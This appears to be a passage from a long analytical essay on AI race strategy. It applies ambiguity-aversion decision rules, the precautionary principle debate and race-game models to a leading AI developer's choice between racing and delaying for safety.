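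Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had done for expected utility. Their main change was to allow for hedging. Someone who doesn't care whether they bet on red or black from the unknown urn can toss a coin to pick the colour, which gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Because mixing two equally ambiguous bets can remove the ambiguity in this way, one of their axioms is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They also weakened the independence condition that corresponds to the sure-thing principle. A preference between two options has to survive mixing both with a fixed payoff, but not with another uncertain option that might hedge one of them. Together with some ordinary conditions, these axioms are equivalent to ranking options by their lowest expected value over a set of priors.

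The rule is still pessimistic. With a range of 10% to 50%, the leader races to avoid a possible loss of 2 points and gives up a possible gain of 15.6. Ellsberg had suggested a milder version, which adapts an idea of Hodges and Lehmann. A person makes a best estimate of the probabilities, decides how confident they are in it, and scores each option by

confidence × expected value on the best estimate + (1 − confidence) × lowest expected value.

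If the leader's best estimate is 30%, the 4-month delay has an expected value of 66.8 and a lowest value of 58. At Ellsberg's illustrative confidence of one quarter, the delay scores 60.2, so the leader narrowly prefers it to racing. With confidence below about 23%, the leader would race.

### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005) takes every prior into account, not only the worst one. One of its examples is a manager who hears different probabilities of success from different experts and has some view of how credible each expert is. The leader could be in the same position if one intelligence analyst put the chance of a 2-month lead at 10%, another put it at 60%, and the leader thought each equally likely to be right.

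The 4-month delay is worth 75.6 if the first analyst is right and 53.6 if the second is. A leader that was neutral about ambiguity would average the two and get 64.6, the same as if it knew that the chance was 35%. An ambiguity-averse leader first applies a function that makes a shortfall count for more than an equal gain, and then averages the results. One such function is −exp(−*a*·*x*), where *x* is the expected value and *a* measures the aversion. For *a* = 0.05, the steps are:

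1. Apply the function to each expected value, which gives −0.0228 for 75.6 and −0.0686 for 53.6.
2. Average the two, which gives −0.0457.
3. Find the certain payoff that would give the same result, which is −ln(0.0457)/0.05, or about 61.7.

Racing is worth 60 under either analyst's estimate, which is less than this delay is worth, so the leader delays. At *a* = 0.1, the same calculation puts the delay at 59.5, so the leader races. The switch comes at about *a* = 0.087. The 8-month delay is worse than racing at any level of aversion, since its average value is below 54 even before adjusting for aversion.

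The leader would give up the difference between 64.6 and 61.7 to replace the conflicting estimates with a known chance of 35%. As *a* rises, the value of the delay falls towards 53.6, the lower of the two expected values, so choosing by the lowest expected value is the limiting case of extreme aversion. Klibanoff and colleagues show that only with straight lines and exponential functions does adding the same amount to every payoff never change the choice.

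"A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity" argues that the main advantage of its model is that it separates what a person believes from how much they dislike doubt. With a set of priors, an official who extends the range from 40% to 50% may have less information or may be more cautious, and the range alone does not show which. In the smooth model, two officials can agree on the analysts' estimates and credibility and disagree only about *a*, which measures dislike of doubt.

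The drawback is that the leader has to assign weights to the priors. A leader that could not choose one prior may reasonably doubt that it can know whether the analysts are equally credible. Klibanoff and colleagues treat these weights as best guesses, less trustworthy than the odds in a lottery, so a cautious person handles them differently. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the model a firmer basis for people who believe that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. That assumption suits repeated events better than a single AI race.

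### Robust control

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control, an engineering method for designing systems that still work when the model behind them is somewhat wrong. The leader keeps one best-guess prior but imagines an opponent who can shift it to make an option worse, at a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. Suppose the best guess gives the three leads equal weight, and the penalty is 50 times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The most damaging shift against the 4-month delay raises the chance of a 2-month lead from 33% to 55%. The expected value falls to about 56, the penalty adds back about 5, and the delay scores 60.7, just enough to beat racing. With a multiplier of 40, the delay scores 59.5 and the leader races. The leader doesn't have to draw a boundary around the acceptable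 priors, because those far from the best guess count for less instead of being excluded, but it still has to choose the multiplier.

### The dispute over rationality

A defender of expected value can object that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. Ellsberg imagines someone who gives them extra weight replying that he would back his best estimate if the stakes were pennies, but that when they are high he also wants to know how much he might lose if it is wrong. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason why such people would do worse in the long run, and pointed out that his rule does not lead them to choose dominated options.

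Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, accept that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable one at a time but argue that they lead to absurd results over time. They call a choice rational if an explanation of its implications, with no new information, would not make the person regret it.

One such implication is that an ambiguity-averse person may refuse free information. Suppose the leader knows that the chance of a 2-month lead is 30%, so the 4-month delay is worth 66.8 and it plans to delay. An informant offers to say whether the lead is short or long. He is either loyal and always right, or a double agent and always wrong, and the leader has no idea which is more likely.

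If the informant says that the lead is long, a 2-month lead is impossible if he is loyal and certain if he is not. The leader's range for the probability of a 2-month lead is now 0 to 100%, so the lowest expected value of delaying is 36, and the leader races. It would also race if he said that the lead was short. A leader that foresaw this would give up as much as 6.8 points to avoid hearing him. A leader with a single prior, under which he was equally likely to be loyal or treacherous, would learn nothing from the report and delay as planned.

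The smooth model has the same difficulty if the leader updates its weights in the usual way. With loyalty and treachery equally likely and *a* = 0.05, either report cuts the value of the delay from 66.8 to 55.5.

Another example from Al-Najjar and Weinstein involves money already spent. A person can pay $3 before a draw from Ellsberg's three-colour urn to receive $10 if the ball is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow and, if it is not, bet on red or black for $10. Someone who judges plans by their lowest expected value would pay the $3 and plan to bet on black, because black and yellow together make up a known 60 balls. If the price were $4, they would keep the money and plan to bet on red. Once they know the ball is not yellow, the two situations differ only in money they cannot get back, yet following the plan means betting on a different colour in each.

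Economists have proposed several repairs:

- The leader can follow its original plan by dropping any prior that would make it change its mind. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that its beliefs would then depend on what it had planned as well as on the evidence.
- Economists can apply the rule only where the set of priors and the order of the news rule out such reversals. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a theory of rational choice should also cover the awkward cases.
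- The leader can foresee its own reversal and refuse the information. They find this no better, because someone who could see the problem coming could change the way they reason instead.

*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* responds that many of these arguments do not apply to several of the newer models. It also argues that Ellsberg's urns are a poor guide to why a reasonable person might want to take ambiguity into account, and that the models help explain economic behaviour whether or not that behaviour is rational. The point about newer models may be right, but the informant example shows that the smooth model is still vulnerable to such arguments without a special rule for updating. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) grant that the Bayesian approach does not answer what makes a belief reasonable, and credit the research on ambiguity with raising the question.

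The objection does not affect the worked example, because the leader there chooses once and learns nothing afterwards. A real leader would receive intelligence reports of uncertain reliability throughout a delay. It could still use a set of priors to choose a plan, but it would need to decide in advance which kinds of report should change that plan.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people choose as they do in Ellsberg's experiments out of habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, so suspicion is sensible, and people carry it over to urns that nobody has rigged. An AI leader does face a rival that can hide its progress. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would agree that caution is reasonable there, but they would model the rival as a player in a game instead of treating the leader's caution as a matter of taste.

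### How people and officials respond

Ellsberg's evidence came mostly from asking colleagues and acquaintances, though he cites a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman with similar results. Later experiments have found a less uniform pattern. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018) found that people avoided ambiguity when they had a moderate chance of a gain, but were neutral toward it or even preferred it when the chance was small or the bet involved losses. A leader that sees being overtaken as a loss might therefore not share the aversion Ellsberg found.

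Officials seem to share the usual aversion. Berger and Bosetti (2020) found that policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference were generally ambiguity averse. Their test used simple bets, so it is weak evidence about how officials would handle an AI race.

Ellsberg expected ambiguity aversion to favour what people are already doing, "even perhaps at high risk", because they think they know the odds of a familiar course and can see how little they know about a new one. He added that their confidence in the familiar course may be mistaken. AI companies are used to racing, so an ambiguity-averse leader may find a delay less attractive partly because nobody has tried one.

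## The objection that precaution recommends both racing and slowing

In the example, two cautious rules, maximin and ambiguity aversion, can lead the leader to race, even though the possible danger of AI seems to call for caution, and caution seems to mean slowing down. Critics of the precautionary principle have long argued that it has this kind of problem, because a precaution can be dangerous too.

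The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy and holds that people should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it. The Rio Declaration, agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry it out.

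The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a damage condition sets out which harms count, a knowledge condition how much evidence of them is enough, and a remedy what to do. Some philosophers treat the principle as a rule about evidence or procedure, but the objection is aimed at versions that prescribe an action. An AI leader using one of those would have to specify all three parts.

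### The argument

Applied to an AI leader, the objection runs as follows:

1. If an action might lead to disaster, avoid it, even without proof that it will.
2. Racing might lead to disaster, because the leader does no safety work.
3. Slowing might lead to disaster, because a more reckless or more oppressive rival might overtake the leader.
4. The leader must either race or slow.
5. So the leader must avoid both, which is impossible.

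Manson made the general point by comparing the precautionary principle with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the mere possibility of hell outweighs everything else. The standard objection is that a different god might punish people who believe for that reason. Manson raised the same objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He argued that it is always possible that the remedy will also cause a catastrophe.

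The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known version of this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He rejects the strong precautionary principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every step a regulator can take, including doing nothing, creates some risk. He repeated the argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He thinks the principle seems useful only because people look at some risks and miss others. They feel losses more than missed gains, fear whatever comes easily to mind, and forget that regulation has side effects.

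In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel, who defends the principle, describes the difficulty as a dilemma. Weak versions require only that uncertainty should not excuse inaction, and critics call them trivial. Strong versions require precautions against any plausible and serious hazard, and critics call them incoherent because the precautions can themselves be hazardous.

People argue from precaution on both sides of the AI debate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. The letter argued that developers should build such systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The fear of a Chinese victory supports racing in much the same way, since nobody has proof of how it would turn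 out. Amodei's proposal to slow down, but by no more than the lead, combines both arguments.

### The calculation in both directions

Choosing by the lowest expected value over a set of priors is a formal kind of precaution, so it can show how far the objection holds. Suppose the leader can race or delay for 4 months. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe from racing, for leader and rival alike, and *q* the chance that the rival overtakes during the delay. Racing is worth 100(1 − *r*), and the delay is worth

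(1 − *q*)(100 − 50*r*) + *q* × 60(1 − *r*).

Both options are worth less as *r* rises, and the delay is worth less as *q* rises, so the leader has to compare them only at the highest values of *r* and *q* it cannot rule out.

| Highest chance of catastrophe from racing | Highest chance of being overtaken | Race | Delay 4 months | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 60 | 58 | Race |
| 60% | 50% | 40 | 47 | Delay |
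| 60% | 70% | 40 | 37.8 | Race |
| 80% | 70% | 20 | 26.4 | Delay |
| 80% | 90% | 20 | 16.8 | Race |

In the top row, the leader knows that racing carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, and it races. If it instead thinks the chance could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, it delays. If it then also becomes less sure of its lead, and thinks the rival's chance of overtaking could be as high as 70%, it races again. More doubt about the danger favours slowing while more doubt about the lead favours racing, so the recommendation can keep switching as new reasons for doubt emerge.

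Doubt about the rival's safety standards also favours racing. Suppose the leader's chance of catastrophe is at most 60% and its chance of being overtaken is at most 50%, as in the second row, but the rival's system might be up to 90% likely to cause a catastrophe. The delay then scores 38 instead of 47, and the leader races.

The strong precautionary principle that Sunstein describes forbids both options, whereas this rule compares them. If the leader can rule out neither certain catastrophe from racing nor certain defeat from slowing, both options score 0 and the rule cannot choose. With any narrower set of priors, the rule gives an answer, though that answer may depend on which doubts the leader has considered.

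### Two kinds of disaster

In the objection, "disaster" means two different things. The table below shows the chance of each outcome if racing has a 40% chance of catastrophe and the rival has a 50% chance of overtaking during a 4-month delay.

| Outcome | Race | Delay 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader wins safely | 60% | 40% |
| Rival wins safely | 0% | 30% |
| Catastrophe from the leader's AI | 40% | 10% |
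| Catastrophe from the rival's AI | 0% | 20% |

Racing ends in catastrophe 40% of the time and delaying 30% of the time. If catastrophe is the only disaster, delaying is therefore safer, even though the rival overtakes half the time. Delaying looks worse only if a safe win by the rival also counts as a disaster. In that case, the leader has a 60% chance of some disaster if it delays and a 40% chance if it races.

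These figures also help with a more technical objection. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may end fatally. He proves that it conflicts with other conditions that a good decision rule should meet. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the stronger of Peterson's two theorems. It begins with a principle so weak that, in Peterson's view, every supporter of precaution should accept it. If two actions can lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one action is sufficiently more likely to do so, choose the other, as long as the chances are not negligible. Peterson then adds three conditions:

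- The decision-maker can rank all the options, and the ranking does not run in a circle.
- The decision-maker never prefers an option to one that is at least as good in every state.
- If a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for it.

Peterson shows that nobody can satisfy all four at once, and concludes that the precautionary principle has to go.

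Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but not its premises. The theorem applies only when the decision-maker can list every possible outcome, and many supporters of the precautionary principle think it matters most when nobody can. The condition about making up for losses also assumes that fatal and non-fatal outcomes can be traded against each other, which supporters of the principle deny.

His remaining objection applies directly to the AI leader. Peterson's weak principle looks only at the most likely fatal outcome of each action. Suppose the leader thinks a safe win by the rival is exactly as bad as a catastrophe. Racing then has one fatal outcome, with a probability of 40%, and delaying has two, with a probability of 30% each. The weak principle therefore favours delaying, even though delaying is more likely to end in disaster (60% against 40%), which is not sensible precaution. Peterson maintained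 in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that he could deal with each of these points, and Boyer-Kassem replied in the same issue that the principle had still not been shown to be incoherent.

Even if Peterson is right, his theorem shows only that one way of formalising precaution clashes with other rules, not that precaution forbids both racing and slowing. He suggests keeping the principle as a guide to what to believe. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, this includes preferring false alarms to missed dangers. That preference would not settle the leader's choice, because a false alarm about AI leads it to slow and a false alarm about the rival leads it to race.

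### A threshold of plausibility

The easiest way to answer Manson is to ignore far-fetched dangers. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, writes that everyone working on the principle seems to agree that a danger has to be a realistic possibility before it justifies precautions. Among realistic dangers, Hopster adds, a worse one needs less evidence to justify precautions than a milder one.

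A threshold like this rules out Pascal's hostile gods, and perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent tyranny. But as Steel points out, the contradiction returns whenever the harm from the precaution is also realistic. Both dangers in an AI race seem realistic. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of disaster is 5 to 10%, and a measured gap of four to eight months makes it quite possible that a rival would overtake during a 4-month delay. Both dangers are also enormous, so neither needs much evidence to justify precaution.

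The case for racing assumes both that the rival would overtake the leader and that its win would be a disaster. If Bauschard is right to doubt that a small lead in models would bring military domination, a plausibility threshold could rule out the danger of a rival's win but not the danger from unsafe AI. The case for slowing also rests on two assumptions, that future systems will be dangerous and that a few months of work would make them safer.

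The threshold is also hard to locate. Hopster describes a puzzle from the philosophers Carter and Peterson about how to combine a probability with the quality of the evidence for it. A leader would have to decide, for example, whether the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of a takeover, which rests on the judgement of a small group, counts for more than a lower figure from a large survey. Turner and Hartzell warn that a very low threshold makes everything a threat, while a very high one stops the principle from applying to the uncertain cases it was meant to cover.

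### Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrows the principle instead. His core precautionary principle applies maximin only when Rawls's three conditions hold and the outcomes are realistic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, his everyday example is buying insurance. Maximin is sensible there because the buyer cares little about the price of the policy and could not accept the loss it covers.

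An AI leader choosing alone does not meet Rawls's conditions, so Gardiner's principle recommends neither racing nor slowing, which avoids the contradiction. If there were a precaution that removed the danger without much sacrifice, the principle would favour it.

Steel thinks this makes the principle too easy. When a precaution sacrifices little and is sure to work, almost every decision rule recommends it. The closest case in the example is a joint 8-month delay that both sides are certain to respect, which is worth 90 at every lead. Expected value, maximin and minimax regret would all choose it, so the leader wouldn't need a special principle. *There is no core to precaution* criticises Gardiner on different grounds, arguing that precaution in fields such as navigation consists of many practices that no single rule can capture.

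### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel thinks the objection can be answered through proportionality, the idea that a precaution should fit the danger. Proportionality is usually taken to mean that a regulator can do less than ban something. Steel finds this insufficient, because even a mild precaution might cause enough harm to call for precautions against it, so he makes the idea more exact with two requirements. Consistency rules out using any version of the precautionary principle that also recommends against the precaution it supports. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

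The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to find a consistent version of the precautionary principle. The decision-maker first sets a safety target and counts failure to meet it as the harm, then looks for the weakest standard of evidence at which the principle can be applied without contradicting itself.

Suppose the leader wants to avoid catastrophe and faces the chances in the table of outcomes. If any possible catastrophe triggers the precautionary principle, it rules out both racing and delaying. If only a chance above 30% triggers it, the principle rules out racing, which has a 40% chance of catastrophe, but not delaying, which has a 30% chance. With that threshold, the leader has a consistent reason to delay.

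Now suppose its target is a safe win of its own. It misses this target 40% of the time by racing and 60% of the time by delaying. If only a chance above 40% triggers the principle, the principle rules out delaying and allows racing, and this version is just as consistent. (Steel's standards of evidence need not be exact percentages, but the difficulty would be the same with words like "likely".)

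Consistency therefore removes the contradiction, but whether the leader should race or slow still depends on the safety target. Steel's account is still useful because it requires the leader to state that target openly, and the efficiency requirement widens the search for precautions. Premise 4 of the objection, that the leader must either race or slow, is not quite true. The leader could instead divert computing power from its customers to safety research, as in Gan's model. This would barely slow the leader, so the danger from a rival gives it no reason to refuse.

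### Can the leader undo it?

The Rio Declaration and many later versions of the principle single out irreversible harm. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason for this in 1974. If a decision-maker is unsure how its options will turn out but expects to learn more, the options it can undo deserve some extra value over those it can't, because they leave it free to use what it learns. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. Loggers who leave a forest standing this year can still cut it down next year, but a cleared rainforest is almost impossible to restore. The argument holds even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

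A catastrophe is irreversible by definition, while a leader can end a delay whenever it likes. If a leader with a 2-month lead noticed after one month that the rival was close, it could resume and finish first, with a payoff of about 66. In the example it gets only 36, because it has to wait out the whole delay. So a delay is reversible until the month the rival passes, provided the leader is watching closely enough.

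The outcome after that depends on whether the leader can catch up again. Suppose it regains its lead half the time and then races to the finish. Being overtaken is then worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 36 = 48, and the 4-month delay beats racing if the leader is more than 37.5% sure of its lead, rather than 55%. An American leader might well catch up by building on Chinese models and using its greater computing power.

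A rival that reaches highly capable AI first might use it to speed up its research or to stop anyone else from competing. Boyer-Kassem suggests that "irreversible" can mean that something cannot be undone within a period that matters to human life. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power for centuries would be irreversible in this sense, although people could in principle overthrow it.

Racing can also keep an option open. The economists Chisholm and Clarke noted that irreversibility sometimes counts against waiting, because greenhouse gases that accumulate now stay in the air for a century or more. Similarly, an AI leader that gives up a month of its lead may not regain it, which is a reason not to slow now if Bostrom, rather than Gan, is right about when safety work does the most good.

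Irreversibility therefore favors slowing if the leader could regain a lost lead, or could see a rival catching up in time to end the delay. If the first company or country to build very powerful AI keeps its advantage permanently, the dangers of racing and slowing are both irreversible, and the argument depends on which would be worse.

### Harm done and harm allowed

Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one. If the leader races and its AI causes a catastrophe, the leader has caused that harm, whereas if it slows and the rival's AI causes the catastrophe, it has at most allowed it. In the table of outcomes, delaying for 4 months cuts the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 40% to 10%.

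In the example, even a small extra weight on such harms can change the decision. With a 50% chance of being overtaken, racing is worth 60 and delaying 58, so the leader delays if it subtracts more than about 7 points for a catastrophe that it causes itself. With a 70% chance, it would have to subtract about 32.

Steel rejects this reply as a general defence of the precautionary principle, because the principle mainly justifies regulation, and regulating is something a government does. A government that forces its AI companies to slow down would be responsible for the results. By this reasoning, the distinction works better for a company that slows itself, since it only refrains from building something. The distinction may even count against a government, which would be actively handing over a lead to avoid a harm that its companies, not the government, would cause.

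The distinction also depends on wording. Hopster notes that people can describe the same remedy as an action or an inaction. Continuing to emit carbon dioxide can count as business as usual or as a reckless experiment. Similarly, racing is both the existing course and an active attempt to build something dangerous. A leader whose work the rival copies also contributes to the rival's system, so it isn't simply a bystander if that system causes a catastrophe. It also makes no difference to the people a catastrophe kills whose AI caused it. The distinction breaks the symmetry only for a company that accepts a special duty not to cause harm and slows by its own choice.

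### The record of past errors

Defenders of the principle also dispute that the two dangers are usually balanced. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall replied that Sunstein assumes any risk triggers the principle and that action and inaction are typically about equally risky. Steel compared cases in which governments responded too slowly to a hazard with supposed cases of excessive caution. The slow responses often led to serious and lasting harm, while the supposed cases of excess often involved no regulation, or mild and easily reversed measures such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. He concluded that where one kind of serious mistake keeps happening, people should correct for it.

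This kind of evidence could break the symmetry, but it comes from asbestos and chemicals, where an unnecessary precaution mostly cost money. An unnecessary delay in an AI race might make the leader lose its lead. A more relevant record would show how often countries have wrongly believed they were racing a dangerous rival, and how often they have wrongly felt safe. The German atomic bomb, the missile gap and the Soviet atomic bomb are too few and too selectively chosen to provide that record.

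### Is extinction worse than domination?

Turner and Hartzell suggest resolving conflicts between precautions by ranking what the precautions protect. Their example is a measure that protects the environment but harms human health. An AI leader could likewise decide that human extinction is worse than domination by a rival, and take precautions against extinction first.

Under this ranking the leader compares only the chances of catastrophe, which are 40% for racing and 30% for a 4-month delay. The delay remains safer however likely the rival is to overtake, as long as the rival is no more reckless than the leader. With a 50% chance of being overtaken, the delay is as dangerous as racing only if the rival's AI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance of being overtaken is below 25%, the delay is safer even if the rival's AI would be certain to cause one.

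A strict ranking goes too far, though. If the rival were 99% likely to overtake, the delay would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 40% to 39.8%, yet the leader would still have to accept almost certain defeat for that 0.2-point reduction. An absolute ban on risking extinction is even less useful. Peterson once formulated a rule that removes any option with some chance of an outcome below a fixed limit. All three options in the example can end in catastrophe, so the rule would remove them all.

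A more moderate ranking gives extinction a much lower value but still allows trade-offs. With a 50% chance of being overtaken, the leader delays if it lowers the value of catastrophe from 0 to below −20, or if it raises the value of a rival's safe win from 60 to above about 67. With a 70% chance of being overtaken, catastrophe would have to be worth less than −180 for the leader to delay.

Critics dispute the ranking itself. During the Cold War, some people said "better red than dead" and others said "better dead than red". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, because either would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Someone who agrees with Ord and expects a rival to create such a dystopia cannot treat extinction as uniquely bad. The ranking can also seem too convenient. Most rivals' wins would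 probably be neither permanent nor as bad as the worst tyranny, and not every catastrophe would kill everyone, so it would be unfair to compare the worst form of either danger with an average form of the other.

### What the objection defeats

The objection succeeds against the strong principle that Sunstein and Manson attacked, but not against precaution in general. If the possibility of disaster alone rules out an action, an AI leader can neither race nor slow. But a leader can weigh the two dangers cautiously and still reach a decision, as the leader using the lowest expected value did in every row of the first table. "Be cautious" is still incomplete advice until the leader specifies which outcomes it most wants to avoid and how much doubt about each it takes seriously.

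Whether precaution recommends racing or slowing depends mostly on which outcome the leader treats as the worst case. A leader that fears catastrophe above all, and thinks its rival no more reckless than itself, has a precautionary reason to slow. One that fears permanent domination just as much has a precautionary reason to race, unless it is fairly confident of its lead. Both can apply the same principle consistently, so neither can win the argument simply by calling its own choice the careful one.

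## When the rival responds to the leader's choice

So far we have assumed that the rival races whatever the leader does, so the leader could treat its lead as fixed. But a rival can decide to slow down, and it can see what the leader does before deciding, which turns the leader's choice into a game.

### Two sides that can both wait

If the rival matches the leader's 4-month delay, delaying beats racing by 80 to 60 whatever the lead, so the leader only needs to know whether the rival will wait. That depends on the rival's own payoffs. Suppose these mirror the leader's, so that the rival values its own safe win at 100, the leader's safe win at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose also that the lead is 2 months and that each side must either race or delay for 4 months.

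| | Rival races | Rival delays |
|---|---|---|
| Leader races | Leader 60, rival 36 | Leader 60, rival 36 |
| Leader delays | Leader 36, rival 60 | Leader 80, rival 48 |

If the leader races, it wins whatever the rival does. If the leader delays, the rival gets 60 by racing past it and 48 by also delaying. Racing therefore dominates delaying for the rival. A leader that works this out races too, so the leader gets 60 and the rival 36, when they could have had 80 and 48 if both had delayed.

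The leader would wait if the rival waited, and only the rival is tempted to cheat, so this is not quite a prisoner's dilemma.

Maximin leads to the same result. The leader races because a delay might leave it with 36. The rival's worst result is 36 whether it races or waits, since the leader may race, but waiting is dominated, so the rival races too. Although both players use a cautious rule, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, compared with 20% if both had waited.

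If racing is more than about 57% likely to end in catastrophe, the rival prefers to wait when the leader waits, because winning a race is worth little if the winner's AI will probably cause one.

The rival's incentive to cheat also disappears if the leader can see it cheating. If the leader notices after a month and resumes in time to finish first, the rival ends up with 40 instead of the 48 it would have had by waiting. In this example, cheating benefits the rival only if the leader takes longer than its lead to notice, so a leader with a small lead needs fast monitoring.

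### Why a nervous leader attracts bluffs

In the table, the rival always does better when the leader delays. A leader delays when its lead looks long, so a rival that is 2 months behind gains by looking 5 or 9 months behind. If the leader is misled, the rival gets 60 instead of 36 and the leader gets 36 instead of 60. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, cites older models of arms races that show a similar pattern. In one, states that others consider weak tend to arm in private because this gets them better terms in later bargaining.

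A rival that is far behind may instead want to look close. A leader sure of a 5-month lead can delay by itself and get 80, so it has no reason to offer anything for the rival's cooperation. A leader that thinks its lead is 2 months would get only 60 by racing, so an agreement that the rival keeps could gain it up to 20 points. The rival could ask for something in return, such as looser export controls on chips. The bluff is risky because the leader races if the talks fail. The rival then gets 36, instead of the 48 it would have had if the leader had been unworried and delayed. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles backfired in a similar way, since they helped persuade the United States to build more of its own.

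A rival can understate its capabilities more easily than it can overstate them. It can keep its best model in-house to look weaker, but it can't release a better model than it has, so to look stronger it must rely on claims or on training a model to do well on the benchmarks.

How easily a leader falls for either bluff depends on its decision rule. A leader using maximin reacts to the possibility of a thin lead, so an unconfirmed rumour of a secret project can frighten it, while no amount of apparent weakness will make it slow down. Either bluff can sway a leader using expected value if its confidence in its lead is near the 55% threshold. People in the leader's own country who want to race also have a reason to exaggerate the rival's progress. These conclusions come from an invented table and show only what a rival would gain by bluffing, not that any AI developer does it.

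### A game between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint from May 2026 that has not yet had peer review, models racing and pausing as a game between two states that are trying to build superintelligence. Each chooses once. The result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, measures how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe win by the other state is worth 1 − *W*.
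- The cost of losing control of the AI, *C*, falls on both states, whichever of them built it.
- The noise, σ, measures how hard it is to predict the winner.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). However, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses has none. The 15% chance of losing control is an assumption, loosely based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave disasters of this size at least a 10% chance.

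The game has four possible outcomes:

- Both states pause, because each fears losing control more than it fears losing the race.
- Both race, even if each thinks the race may end in disaster. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, but would race otherwise.
- Only the leader pauses. It expects to win anyway, while the follower sees a chance to overtake.

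The table below shows which values of *C* lead to each outcome under the preprint's formulas when *W* is 1, which means losing safely is worth nothing.

| Gap (Δ) | Noise (σ) | Both race | Depends on trust | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0 | 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Never | Above 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |
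| 0.3 | 0.2 | Below 0.2 | Never | 0.2 to 1.9 | Above 1.9 |

More noise makes it easier for both states to pause, because racing raises a state's chance of winning by less. When two states are level and one pauses, racing raises the other's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the noise σ is 0.1, but only to 68% if σ is 0.2. The 15% danger is the same in both cases. A small drawback of more noise is that a leader with a gap of 0.3 becomes less sure of winning, so if *C* is very low it no longer pauses while the follower races.

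*W* and *C* affect the choices only through the ratio *W* / (1 + *C*), which is the same quantity as enmity in the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A *W* of 1 and a *C* of 1.5, for instance, give the worked example's enmity of 0.4. With those values, two states that are level both race if σ is 0.1. If σ is 0.2, whether they race depends on trust between them.

The preprint describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas one state always wins, and σ only makes it harder to predict which. Both states know the gap exactly. The preprint conjectures that doubt about the gap would make a pause more likely, but does not test this. It also assumes that a pause makes the winner's AI perfectly safe, which favours pausing.

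### Does it help to know who is ahead?

The 2016 model gives a reason to think that knowing the gap is dangerous. Each team gives up part of its capability for safety. The team with the most capability left is certain to win, and the chance of disaster depends only on how much safety the winner chose. If the teams care enough about winning, the danger rises as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. When two teams learn that they are almost level, whichever is behind can turn a certain loss into a certain win by cutting its safety effort slightly, so they keep undercutting each other.

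Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed the assumption that the slightest advantage decides the race. In their model, better performance raises a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and they call a race more decisive if small advantages matter more. They compared three cases, in which nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows every team's.

Public information lowers the danger when teams learn they are far apart, because they compete less, and raises it when they learn they are close, because they cut corners. In very decisive races the increase in danger is larger, so the 2016 result holds. In less decisive races the decrease is larger, so public information makes the race safer. Teams that know only their own capability can't tell whether they are close to their rivals, so they keep taking risks even when cutting corners gains them little.

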